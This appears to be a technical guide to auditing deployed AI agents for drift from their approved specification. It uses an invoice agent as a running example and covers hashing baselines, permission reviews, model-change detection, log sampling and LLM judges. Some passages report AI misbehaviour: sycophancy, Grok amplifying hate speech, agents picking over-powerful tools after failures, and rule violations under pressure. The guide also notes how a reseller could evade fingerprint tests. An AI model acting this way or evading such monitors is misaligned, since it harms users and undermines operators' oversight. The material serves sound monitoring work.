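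Some Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, though the model's name was correct throughout. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The same snapshot can therefore behave differently depending on which platform serves it, so the specification's model entry should also name the platform.

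### Changes in data and memory

An agent's data connections can stay the same while the data behind them changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical queries to tools on 16 MCP servers. In ten rounds of testing from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, although every recorded server version was unchanged. One of the seven tools reports current conditions, so its answers should change. A difference in the data is a reason to investigate, but often means the tool is working as intended.

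Suppose a clerk merges the records of two suppliers with similar names and keeps the wrong email address. The invoice agent now sends its questions about one supplier's invoices to the other. It still emails "only the address on the register", and none of its settings have changed.

An agent's instructions affect how much the data it reads can steer it. Grok was already reading users' posts before July 2025, but xAI found that it began to reinforce any hate speech in a thread after the old instruction to reflect a post's tone came back. Editing a prompt can make a data source risky even if it was harmless when it was approved, so a reviewer who finds a changed prompt should also recheck what the agent reads.

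Memory can change through deliberate storage or by accident. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code lose memory. Anthropic meant to clear the agent's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it on every later turn as well. The agent therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

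An agent might also drift simply because its history piles up. Old material can crowd out what matters for the current task, and small errors may compound because each output becomes an input to the next step. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) explores this with 847 simulated workflows in which several agents work together on business automation, financial analysis or compliance. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as its baseline, and an index combines 12 measures of stability, including which tools the agents choose, how often they agree with each other and how often a person has to step in.

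In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative drop of 42%.

These numbers come from a simulation, not from live agents. Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two older Claude models, and generated the labels for correct answers from the task specifications. How fast the simulated agents drift and how much harm it does therefore depend on the simulation's assumptions. The results can't show how fast real agents drift, or whether they drift in this way at all. At most, they suggest what to measure in a live system.

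The 42% figure compares workflows that Rath had already sorted by their score on the index, so it doesn't describe the decline of a typical agent. The median onset of 73 interactions is based on when the index falls below 0.85, whereas the paper's method section sets the threshold at 0.75 for three windows in a row, which would give a later onset. Each score covers 50 interactions, so the index can't register drift much before the fiftieth, and a quarter of the onsets came by interaction 52.

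Figures like these are soon treated as observations. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) acknowledges that Rath's workflows were simulated, but cites the results under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" to support a claim about how soon agents fail. Its broader point, that an agent can stay fully authorised while its behaviour drifts, doesn't depend on those numbers.

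The invoice agent has no memory and handles each invoice separately, so it accumulates little history. It would accumulate more if someone ran a whole day's invoices through one session to save money.

### Permissions that accumulate

Engineers grant an agent access to solve an immediate problem, and leaving that access in place rarely causes trouble that anyone notices. The engineer who gave the invoice agent write access at month-end did so for a reason, but nothing reminded him to remove it afterwards.

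An agent can also gain access indirectly. For example, an administrator might put the invoice agent's account in a group called "finance automation", along with an agent that prepares payslips. If somebody later gives the group access to payroll, the invoice agent gets it too. A reviewer who reads only the permissions attached directly to the account won't see this. The export has to show effective permissions, meaning everything the account can do, including what it inherits from groups.

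A tool update can widen an agent's authority without anyone granting it more. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines compatible updates, meaning those that keep every old call valid. One mobile-automation server added two inputs for local file paths to 37 of its tools, and an error-tracking server added an input for a regional endpoint to 15 of its tools. A test for broken calls would have passed, but an agent could now name a file or a destination that it previously couldn't.

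This evidence is weaker than that for other kinds of change. *SchemaCaps* shows that such updates exist in real servers, but two packages account for most of the changes in its main count. It doesn't estimate how common these updates are, and it documents wider authority, not resulting harm.

### Migration between environments

Moving an agent to a new environment rarely transfers its whole configuration. The prompt and code may be copied as files, while permissions, passwords, thresholds and connections remain in the old environment's settings. Unless someone recreates them, the new environment uses its own defaults. For example, if the $1,000 threshold is a setting in the old payment system, the new system might start with no threshold.

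The substituted personas in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* show how far an agent can drift from its specification. A research assistant for an archive of about 6,900 documents lost three of its six personas in a move.

Each persona had its own rules for wording a search and ranking the results, and a kind of material to play down. One persona, for example, traced collaborations between authors and gave less weight to work by a single author. Replacing a persona could therefore change which documents a researcher saw. The roster changed before any user interaction, so anyone using behaviour recorded after the move as a baseline would have taken the wrong roster as normal. The case shows that a tool used to build an agent, here apparently an AI assistant, can alter the agent while copying it. It is a single case from the developers' own work, so it doesn't show how often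 migrations go wrong.

The description of an environment can also be wrong from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet. Anthropic had earlier attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Each organisation could have checked its own part and still missed the mismatch. If an agent is specified to have no internet access, a test run from inside the environment should try to reach an outside address.

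A smaller mismatch, between the version tested and the version in use, can make tests less reliable. Anthropic was slow to reproduce the Claude Code problems in 2026 partly because unrelated internal experiments hid or complicated them. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers receive. Likewise, a company that tests its invoice agent in a copy of the live system should first confirm that the copy has the same settings.

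### People find new purposes

Scope drift can happen without any technical change, when people start using an agent for new purposes. One of the biggest lessons OpenAI drew from the GPT-4o episode was that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier. This use made sycophancy more dangerous, because flattery can do more harm to someone asking whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking about a spreadsheet. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-launch tests didn't yet include that work, and none of them specifically tracked sycophancy.

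In a company, using the agent for the new purpose may look sensible. Suppose staff find that the invoice agent is quicker than the expenses team and start sending contractors' expense claims to the invoice mailbox. The agent holds the claims because they have no purchase orders. Staff then ask purchasing to create orders for money already spent, and the claims go through.

Every payment now matches a purchase order, as the specification requires, but the match no longer shows that anybody agreed to the spending in advance. A reviewer could find this by listing purchase orders dated later than the invoices they match, but not by checking the agent's settings or error rate.

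### Which changes leave a trace

A reviewer who compares the agent's settings with the baseline will see only some of these changes, depending mostly on who made them and where.

| Change | Trace in the organisation's own configuration? | Other places to look |
|---|---|---|
| Staff edit the prompt or a setting | Yes, if the export includes the full text the model receives | Edit history and change tickets |
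| Staff add or upgrade a tool | Yes | Deployment records |
| Somebody grants more access | Yes, though often in the access-management system and not the agent's own files | Group memberships and help desk tickets |
| A team moves the agent | Yes, if the reviewer compares it with the approved specification | Tests run inside the new environment |
| A vendor changes a default or built-in prompt | No | Release notes and changes in behaviour |
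| A supplier changes a tool that it hosts | No | Saved tool definitions and the records of connected systems |
| A provider replaces the model or runs it incorrectly | No | The provider's changelog and repeated tests |
| Data or stored memory changes | No, unless somebody turned memory on | The stored content and answers to repeated queries |
| People use the agent for something new | No | Logged requests and interviews |

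Whether a change to a tool shows up in the organisation's records depends on where the software runs. If the organisation installs a fixed version on its own machines, an upgrade changes the version number in its records. If the supplier hosts the tool, the organisation's settings contain only an address, which stays the same even when the supplier changes the tool.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records includes the tools' definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. An organisation that wants to compare a tool with the one it approved therefore has to save its own copy of the definition when it approves the tool.

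Changes that leave no trace in the settings may still appear in the organisation's logs. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim she made, but it closely matches the symptoms she described. She could do this analysis only because the old session files still existed. A company that deletes its agent's logs after 30 days would have no logs from the start of a quarter to compare with those from the end.

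## Comparing the recorded configuration with the deployed one

A reviewer compares an agent's approved configuration with its deployed one in six steps:

1. Confirm that the inventory of agents is complete.
2. Export the live configuration from the system that runs the agent.
3. Put the approved and live versions into a common format.
4. Compare them in both directions, looking for anything present but unapproved and anything approved but absent.
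5. Match each difference to a change ticket.
6. List the differences that remain unexplained.

A mistake in an early step makes later steps report fewer differences than actually exist. For example, if an agent is missing from the inventory, the comparison skips it and any drift in its configuration goes unreported.

### Completing the inventory

*Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, written for financial firms that use Microsoft products, has reviewers check that the agent inventory is complete before they check its accuracy, and stop if it is incomplete. Reviewers list the agents found in six places where an agent could exist or leave a trace, including the admin centres for Microsoft 365 and Power Platform, the identity directory and the audit log. They then merge these lists and compare the result with the inventory.

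Suppose the invoice agent's company has 40 agents in its inventory. The merged list contains 44, and 38 appear in both. That leaves six agents nobody recorded and two recorded agents that don't appear in any source. The playbook divides the number of agents in both lists by the merged total, which gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Its minimum is 95% for the least strict of its three tiers and 99.5% for the strictest. Even when the rate is high, an unrecorded agent could be one that makes payments, so the playbook also requires a ticket for every missing agent.

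It uses the term "reconciliation theater" for a perfect score that reviewers get by checking only the agents they already knew about. In the example, leaving out the six unknown agents would give 38 out of 38. An incomplete list can have the same effect. Power Platform's portal displays at most 500 agents, so organisations with more have to query the underlying data. Even a perfect score that counts every agent in these sources doesn't rule out agents elsewhere, such as one that an employee runs on a laptop.

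### Exporting the live configuration

A team's notes, and even its deployment files, describe what the team meant to deploy. The reviewer needs what is actually running, which usually takes several exports. For the invoice agent, these are:

- the settings and full prompt text, from the platform that runs the agent
- the tool list and each tool's definition, from the servers that provide the tools
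- effective permissions, including those inherited from groups, from the access-management system
- the $1,000 approval rule, from the payment system
- the model identifier in recent call records, from the model provider

Exports taken at different times can differ simply because someone changed a setting in between. Power Platform also takes about 15 minutes to refresh its list of agents. Reviewers following the inventory playbook therefore wait at least 20 minutes after the last recorded change before taking an export. They fingerprint the saved files at the start and end of the review to show that nobody altered them.

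AWS recommends exporting the configurations of the development, staging and production environments on a schedule and comparing them. This can reveal drift that built up over months without any single change raising an alarm. But comparing the environments only with each other would miss an unapproved change made in all three, so each has to be compared with the approved baseline.

### Formatting, comparing and matching to tickets

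The approved version may be a table in a document, while the export is a long settings file. To compare them, the reviewer gives the fields the same names and units, sorts any list whose order has no effect, and removes values that change by themselves, such as counters.

Processing the recorded and deployed text differently before comparing them can cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a scanner that removed stray spaces from tool servers' descriptions before fingerprinting them. A later check fingerprinted the raw text and wrongly flagged 34 of 781 records as out of date. Bharti advises using the original code or reproducing its formatting exactly. Removing too much before the comparison can hide real changes. *ProbeID* ignores fields such as timestamps when it compares tools' answers, and the paper acknowledges that this can hide a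 change confined to those fields.

The comparison has to run in both directions because a missing safeguard is easy to overlook. If the payment system had lost its rule for payments above $1,000, a reviewer checking each line of the export against the specification would see no suspicious line. The reviewer would find the missing rule only by looking for each entry of the specification in the export.

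A change ticket explains a difference only if it names this agent, describes the value now deployed, and was approved before the change. Tickets can also show that an approved change never happened, for example when somebody closed a request to remove access but the access stayed in place.

The inventory playbook adds a check that starts from the audit log. For each logged change to an agent's connectors, knowledge sources, model or scope, reviewers look for confirmation that somebody reviewed the agent's record again. The deadline for this review ranges from 48 hours to 30 days, depending on the tier. This check can find a change that somebody made and reversed between two exports, which comparing the exports would miss.

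### How KYA detects a changed definition

*KYA* automates the formatting and comparison for a single agent. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the 18 chosen fields from the agent's current definition and ignore the rest.
2. Encode them as canonical JSON, a standard way of writing structured data in which the same content always produces the same text.
3. Compute a hash of that text with SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a different code.
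4. Compare the result with the approved hash. If they match, report no drift.
5. If they differ, use the approved hash to look up the stored copy of the approved definition, and return a list of the fields that changed.

The stored copy is essential because nobody can recover the text from its hash. An organisation that kept only the hash would know that something had changed, but not whether it was the prompt or a tool. With the copy, KYA can identify the changed field, record the finding and send it to an operator for review.

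An organisation building its own version should pay attention to the order of lists, because canonical JSON sorts field names but leaves lists as they are. Two exports containing the same tools in a different order would produce different hashes.

The algorithm's result also depends on where the software gets the current definition. If it reads the definition from a file in the team's code repository, the hash will match no matter how much somebody has changed the running agent.

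Kolawole Quadri, who wrote the paper, works at Veldt Labs, which develops the tool. Quadri's tests confirm that versioning and drift detection run correctly on four kinds of database, but they don't measure how many real changes the detector catches in organisations that use it. This gap matters less than it would for a statistical detector, because SHA-256 reliably exposes any change to a field it covers. The open questions are whether the 18 fields are the right ones and whether the definition comes from the live agent.

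### Signed baselines and two timestamps

An engineer who could edit both the agent and the stored hash could make them match. To prevent this, *KYA* lets an organisation sign the hash of an approved definition with a private key. An auditor can then check the signature with the matching public key, and a substituted hash would fail the check. This protects the baseline only if the engineers who change the agent can't use the private key. For the invoice agent, the finance director should control that key.

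For every version of a definition, KYA also stores when the change happened, according to the reporting software, and when the database received the report. Suppose somebody adds a tool in September and, on 1 October, enters it in the history with the date 30 June, so that it seems to predate the approval on 1 July. The database still records that it received the entry on 1 October, and the 93-day gap shows that the change was reported late. A gap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove tampering, because a slow connection or a wrong clock can also cause one.

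The history is append-only. When an operator reverts to an old definition, KYA adds a copy of it as a new version and keeps the later ones. The inventory playbook similarly protects the review files. Each review's record includes a hash of the previous review's evidence list, so a later edit to that list would break the hash chain.

KYA uses a single secret key for its evidence log, and whoever holds that key could forge entries. Quadri leaves for future work a design that requires several parties to sign.

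### What a matching hash can miss

*KYA* acknowledges that the hash can't detect changes in the provider's model, the data a tool returns or the documents the agent retrieves. Other checks detect some changes of each kind.

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* checks whether a model has changed by sending it a single letter, "x", and asking for one token (a word or part of a word). Some providers return log probabilities with the token, which show how likely the model considered each possible token. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages them over several responses from each period and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In tests on five small open-weight models, it detected changes as small as one step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146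 for an earlier method that compares longer answers.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then sends them repeatedly. Either method can show that something changed, but not whether the agent now handles invoices differently.

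**Changes to tools.** An organisation that saved each tool's definition at approval can compare its hash with that of the deployed definition and investigate any difference. Bharti found that 3.3% of server descriptions in the official MCP registry changed within 30 days. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, not the tool definitions given to the model. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a signed public log of tool definitions and a hash field in registries, and presents both as untested.

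Hashing a definition also can't reveal a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. Repeated test requests like those in *ProbeID* can catch some of these changes, if the organisation records the tool's answers at approval. Of the seven tools whose answers changed in that study, three changed after a reinstall of the same version, because a change in a supporting library had altered the wording of error messages.

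In a trial with deliberately altered tools, this check reduced the number of tasks in which an agent received wrong values from 15 to 9 out of 16. The remaining wrong values all came from two tools that passed every time because none of the recorded requests triggered the change. The check also can't detect a side effect that leaves the tool's answer unchanged, such as the hidden email copies sent by `postmark-mcp`. Test requests run the real tool, so any that aren't read-only, such as a request to "draft payment", should go to a test copy.

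**Changes to retrieved documents.** An agent that answers questions from policy documents can log the version of each document it retrieves. A reviewer can then tell whether a new answer came from a new document. This works less well for the invoice agent, because staff update the supplier register every day and a hash of the whole register would never match the approved one. It is more useful to record which bank details and email addresses have changed since the last review, and who changed each one.

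### Permissions granted and permissions used

Comparing what software is allowed to do with what it does is an old technique. *Ajar* (2026) traces it to Stowaway, a 2011 tool that compared the permissions an application requested with the ones its code needed. Many of the applications it checked had requested more than they needed.

Excess permissions are still common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Neither figure measures how often the excess caused harm, but both suggest that a reviewer should expect to find excess permissions, and that a long list of unused ones isn't by itself a sign of an attack.

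AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* describes how to make the comparison. Software searches the activity logs for each permission attached to the agent's account and lists those the agent didn't use during the period. A person then reviews the list, because the logs don't show whether the agent will need a permission for upcoming work. The invoice agent might open archived purchase orders only at year-end, so a review in October would show that access as unused.

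The reviewer should add a third list, the permissions that somebody approved. If the agent doesn't use an approved permission, it may be unnecessary, and the owner should say whether the agent still needs it. An unapproved permission is configuration drift even if the agent has never used it. If the agent has used it, the reviewer also has to find out what the agent did with it.

Unused access matters because an agent may start using it without any change to its settings. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents based on eleven models a choice between more and less powerful tools. Most of the agents sometimes chose the more powerful tool when the less powerful one was sufficient, and did this much more often after a tool failed. Rates varied widely, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 staying below 10%, and newer models may do better. Still, an agent whose usual tool fails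 may try one it has not used for months.

### Signals of a clear breach

Some differences are serious enough to act on before the next review. FSI-AgentGov's *Spec* sets a response to each of its "hard" signals:

- **New tool:** block it where possible, escalate, and open a ticket.
- **New data source:** alert someone, open a ticket and consider blocking access.
- **Prohibited label, or a request that a data policy blocks:** escalate.
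- **New version without a ticket:** escalate, and consider disabling the agent until somebody approves it.

For the first three, the playbook expects someone to begin assessing the problem within 15 to 30 minutes.

These signals are precise, and each gives the investigator a log entry to start from. But the first three depend on the agent's actions. A new tool triggers no signal until the agent calls it, and a new folder triggers none until the agent opens it. Comparing the settings can find both before the agent uses them, so the signals supplement that comparison but can't replace it.

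### When the checking tools are faulty

If a log shows no calls to a tool, the tool may be unused or the log may be broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in cloud infrastructure, where engineers write the specification as code and AI agents can check whether the running system matches it. If a checking tool silently returns the wrong answer, an agent may report nonexistent drift or miss real drift.

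RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifier picks a property from the specification, such as whether a server is reachable. A tool generation agent writes a command to test it, runs the command and adds the result to a shared history. The verifier may reach a conclusion only after a set number of checks, each with a different tool. If two checks are required, the system might ping the server and then send it a message. The design assumes that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

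The baseline was a ReAct agent, a common design in which one agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both systems used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and could take up to 45 steps. The tasks came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in cloud systems. To imitate a faulty tool, the researchers made the function that reads logs, or the one that reads performance metrics, return empty text with no error message. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed correctly.

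| System | All tools correct | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA with two checks averaged 50.0% across the two faulty conditions, while ReAct averaged 27.3%. With three checks, RIVA completed no tasks. The benchmark didn't offer enough ways to test the same property, so the system usually kept looking for a third until it ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest having the system continue with lower confidence instead.

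The RIVA paper attributes most of the improvement with correct tools to the division of labour. Yet the one-check version divides the work the same way and did no better than ReAct, so the second check seems to matter more. The effect of faulty tools is also less clear than the headline result suggests. A faulty tool barely lowered ReAct's average, and RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than with correct ones, so differences of a few points may be mostly noise.

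RIVA still failed about half of its tasks, which involved finding faults in cloud systems rather than comparing an agent with its approved specification. It isn't reliable enough to check an agent against its specification unsupervised. But a human reviewer can apply the same principle by confirming any important finding with a second method, especially a finding that nothing happened.

### The invoice agent's four differences

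Suppose the company compares the invoice agent's deployed configuration with the recorded one on 1 October 2026, three months after the finance director approved the agent. The agent is in the inventory, and its four approved tools, the clerk's $1,000 threshold and the daily limits are in place. But the comparison also finds four differences.

| Part | Approved | Deployed | Change ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
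| Model | One snapshot, by its full identifier | A short name, which the provider pointed at a newer snapshot on 9 September | None |
| System prompt | Version 3 | Version 3 with two sentences reworded to sound friendlier | Approved, with the same wording |
| Tools | Four | A fifth, "update supplier", which can edit bank details; no calls so far | None |
| Data access | The supplier register and the purchase-order database | Also read access to a payroll folder; never opened | One that covers a different agent |

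The model setting hasn't changed since launch, so comparing July's export with October's would show no difference. An engineer entered the short name in July, when it pointed to the approved snapshot. Comparing October's export with the specification shows that the short name doesn't match the full identifier, and the provider's call records confirm that calls have gone to the newer snapshot since 9 September. Checking the export against the specification on launch day would have caught the mistake before it had any effect.

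The prompt's hash no longer matches, and a field-by-field comparison shows the reviewer which two sentences changed. They appear in emails that ask suppliers about mismatched invoices. The accounts payable manager had asked for a friendlier tone, and the approved ticket contains the deployed wording. That explains the difference, but the specification still has the old text.

The fifth tool is easier to miss because it signs in to the supplier register with its own account, so the permissions of the agent's account look correct. The reviewer finds it in the tool list, and deployment records show that an engineer added it on 18 September. The agent's log contains no calls to it. The log could be faulty, so the reviewer confirms that it recorded calls to the other four tools over the same days, then checks the register's history for edits by the tool's account and finds none. But these checks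 cover only 13 days, and changing bank details is one of the specification's excluded uses.

The agent inherits the payroll access from the "finance automation" group. KYA's fingerprint probably wouldn't detect it, because nobody changed the agent's declared definition. FSI-AgentGov's signals wouldn't detect it either until the agent opened a file. An approved ticket from August gave the group access so that another agent could prepare payslips. The ticket doesn't mention the invoice agent, so it doesn't justify that agent's access to payroll files.

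The reviewer therefore lists three unexplained differences: the model name, the fifth tool and the payroll access. For each one, the reviewer notes the date of the change, who made it if the records show that, and the evidence. The prompt goes on a separate list of approved changes that the specification doesn't yet include.

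## Checking whether the agent behaves as specified

An agent can match its approved settings exactly and still behave differently from the agent the approver tested, because the model, tools and data behind those settings can all change. Even when nothing has changed, models don't always follow their instructions, so a matching system prompt shows only that the model receives the approved text.

Some AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and researchers have tested how closely the models comply. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model wrote test prompts for each statement in such a document, the model under test answered them, and a third model judged the answers. The highest average compliance was 84%, for Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet on the company's own document, Claude's Constitution. *BMMS* (2026) pressured models to break the rules that OpenAI's Model Spec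 marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o's violation rate was 41.5%, and the later GPT-5.5's was 31.7%. Two models from other developers had lower rates, 22.0% and 23.2%.

These figures can't predict how often an invoice agent will break a rule. The prompts in *BMMS* applied pressure that most invoices don't, and newer models may comply more often. The score also depends on the document, since every model in that study did better on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. An organisation therefore has to measure its own agent against its own specification. It can rerun the acceptance tests, sample logged work, compare the agent's mix of actions with the mix at approval, and compare the declared human oversight with what people did.

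### Rerunning the acceptance tests

The reviewer runs the same cases as on the day of approval, the same number of times, with the settings now deployed. The reviewer can judge some cases without statistics. For example, if a direct attempt to edit the supplier register through the invoice agent's account succeeds even once, the account has access it shouldn't have.

Cases that depend on the model's judgement are harder to interpret. Suppose the agent passed 49 of 50 runs at approval and passes 46 of 50 now. If the agent hadn't changed and the five failures had fallen at random across the 100 runs, four or more would land in the newer set about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a decline. With 200 runs each time and the same pass rates (196 and 184 passes), chance would put 16 or more of the 20 failures in the newer set less than 1% of the time. A reviewer who sees a small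 drop should run more cases before drawing a conclusion.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* proposes rerunning a fixed set of 15 prompts whenever the model version changes. It also suggests scoring style separately from substance, which suits business agents too. In the paper's trial, a sceptical character and an earnest one, built on the same model, sounded very different but gave much the same core advice on two prompts. The invoice agent's emails now have an approved friendlier tone, so a grader should check whether each email names the right mismatch and ignore how warm it sounds.

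The other suggestion is to pair each test that applies pressure with a version of the same case without it. For example, a supplier might insist that a mismatched invoice is correct and threaten late fees. If the agent drafts a payment under pressure but holds the invoice without it, the pressure caused the failure. The paper's evidence comes from preliminary case studies, so it supports the design of such tests more than any particular result.

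A fixed set of tests can't reveal problems outside the cases it covers. The invoice agent passes all its acceptance tests in October, including one that checks that a payment of $1,000.01 waits for a clerk. But the tests run in a copy of the payment system, and the live system behaves differently.

### Detecting a changed model

Full reruns of the acceptance tests take time, so it helps to have a quick test that shows when the model behind a programming interface has changed. If it has changed, the reviewer can rerun the acceptance tests immediately instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

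*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses sensitive prompts, for which two next tokens have almost equal probability. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable token, tiny numerical differences make the answer flip between the two. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one answer then dominates. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, then collected three answers to each prompt at every later check.

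The researchers tested this method on nine small open-weight models that they had deliberately altered. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it scored the altered one higher about 90% of the time. Hourly checks cost roughly $2.20 a year. At that cost, the next-best method that reads only text did so 61% of the time. The researchers found suitable prompts on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

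*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives some idea of how often such a check might raise an alarm. It reports 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of endpoint monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a one-in-five chance of a suspected change in any quarter. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

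A company may also reach a model through a reseller, which could substitute a cheaper one. To detect this, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The test compares the reseller's fingerprint with one from a trusted source, question by question, and combines the results into a single probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. Across 16 models and 240 possible substitutions, the test had high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis.

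The fingerprint can also change when the model hasn't. Miao and colleagues found that minor configuration changes, such as a different system prompt, triggered the test for some models. A company should therefore send the questions with the same settings every time, and treat an alarm as a sign that something in the service has changed, though not necessarily the model. A dishonest reseller could defeat the test by recognising the questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

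*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses that weakness with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It tests whether the deployed model behaves identically to the declared one. The test requires full access to a reference copy of the declared model, so it cannot be used for most proprietary models.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that even an honest provider's ordinary operations can mean that an endpoint's name no longer refers to the model that somebody evaluated.

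### Sampling logged work

Acceptance tests use invented cases, so the reviewer has to read some of the agent's logged work to find out what it did with real ones. For the invoice agent, that means choosing drafts at random from the whole quarter and checking that each matches an open purchase order in supplier, currency and total.

A clean sample limits how common breaches can be, but doesn't rule them out. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the breach rate is the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%. This limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

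| Clean random cases | Breach rate ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that a sample this size catches a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 6% |
| 299 | 1% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

The invoice agent drafted about 2,000 payments in the quarter. Suppose the reviewer reads 60 and finds no breach. The upper limit on the breach rate is then just under 5%, so almost 100 of the 2,000 drafts could still be bad. A single breach in the sample would raise the limit to about 8%. If one draft in 1,000 goes to the wrong supplier, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one.

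The arithmetic holds only if the cases are chosen at random and the reader notices every breach. A sample from one quiet week is weak evidence about month-end. If the reader overlooks one breach in five, 60 clean cases rule out only breach rates above about 6%.

Sampling suits rules that take judgement to check. Where a database query can test a rule, the reviewer should check every record, for example by listing every email to an address that isn't on the register or every payment above $1,000 without an approval. Rare but serious faults also need a full check or a technical block, because a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 cases to catch a fault that occurs once in 1,000, and the agent handles fewer than that in a quarter.

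### Language models as judges

A language model can read all 2,000 drafts and flag the suspicious ones, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of the drafts (1%) break a rule, and the model catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of good drafts. It flags 18 real breaches and 99 good drafts, so only 15% of its flags are correct. A person can still read 117 flagged drafts much faster than 2,000, but reporting the raw flag count as the number of breaches would put the breach rate at nearly 6% when it is 1%.

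The two breaches that the judge missed are much harder to find because they are among 1,883 unflagged drafts. A random sample of 60 of those drafts would have about a 6% chance of including one. It is more practical to give the judge drafts whose correct verdicts people have already agreed on, including plenty of breaches, and count its errors.

*KYA* requires the judge to support its verdict with quotations and rejects the verdict if they don't match the source word for word. This catches invented evidence, but not a judge that quotes an invoice correctly and misinterprets the rule, or one that misses a violation. KYA also gives less weight to quality signals, some of which come from such judges, than to events like a blocked tool call, because quality signals have a higher false-positive rate.

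If the provider of the judge model updates it in September, the measured breach rate may jump even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should pin the judge's model snapshot and keep its prompt under version control, then rerun the agreed set each quarter. The 84% in *SpecEval* also partly reflects how accurately the judging model scored the answers.

### Comparing the mix of actions

A reviewer who reads individual cases can miss a gradual change in the agent's behavior if each action looks reasonable on its own. To detect such a change, the reviewer counts how often the agent takes each kind of action and compares each kind's share of the total with its share at approval.

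Suppose the invoice agent took 2,000 actions in its first three weeks and another 2,000 in the last three weeks of September. Lookups fell from 70% to 55%, drafts stayed at 25%, and emails rose from 5% to 20%. Two common measures turn this shift into a single number:

- **Kullback-Leibler divergence** (new from old): for each action, multiply the new share by ln(new share ÷ old share), then add the results.
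- **Population stability index (PSI):** for each action, multiply (new share − old share) by ln(new share ÷ old share), then add the results.

| Action | At approval | Late September | Divergence term | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 70% | 55% | −0.133 | 0.036 |
| Payment drafts | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Emails | 5% | 20% | 0.277 | 0.208 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Both totals are zero when the two mixes are identical. The divergence is 0.14 nats (using natural logarithms) or 0.21 bits (using base-2 logarithms). It depends on direction, and measuring old from new gives about 0.10 nats. The PSI is the sum of the two directions, so it is the same whichever period is called new.

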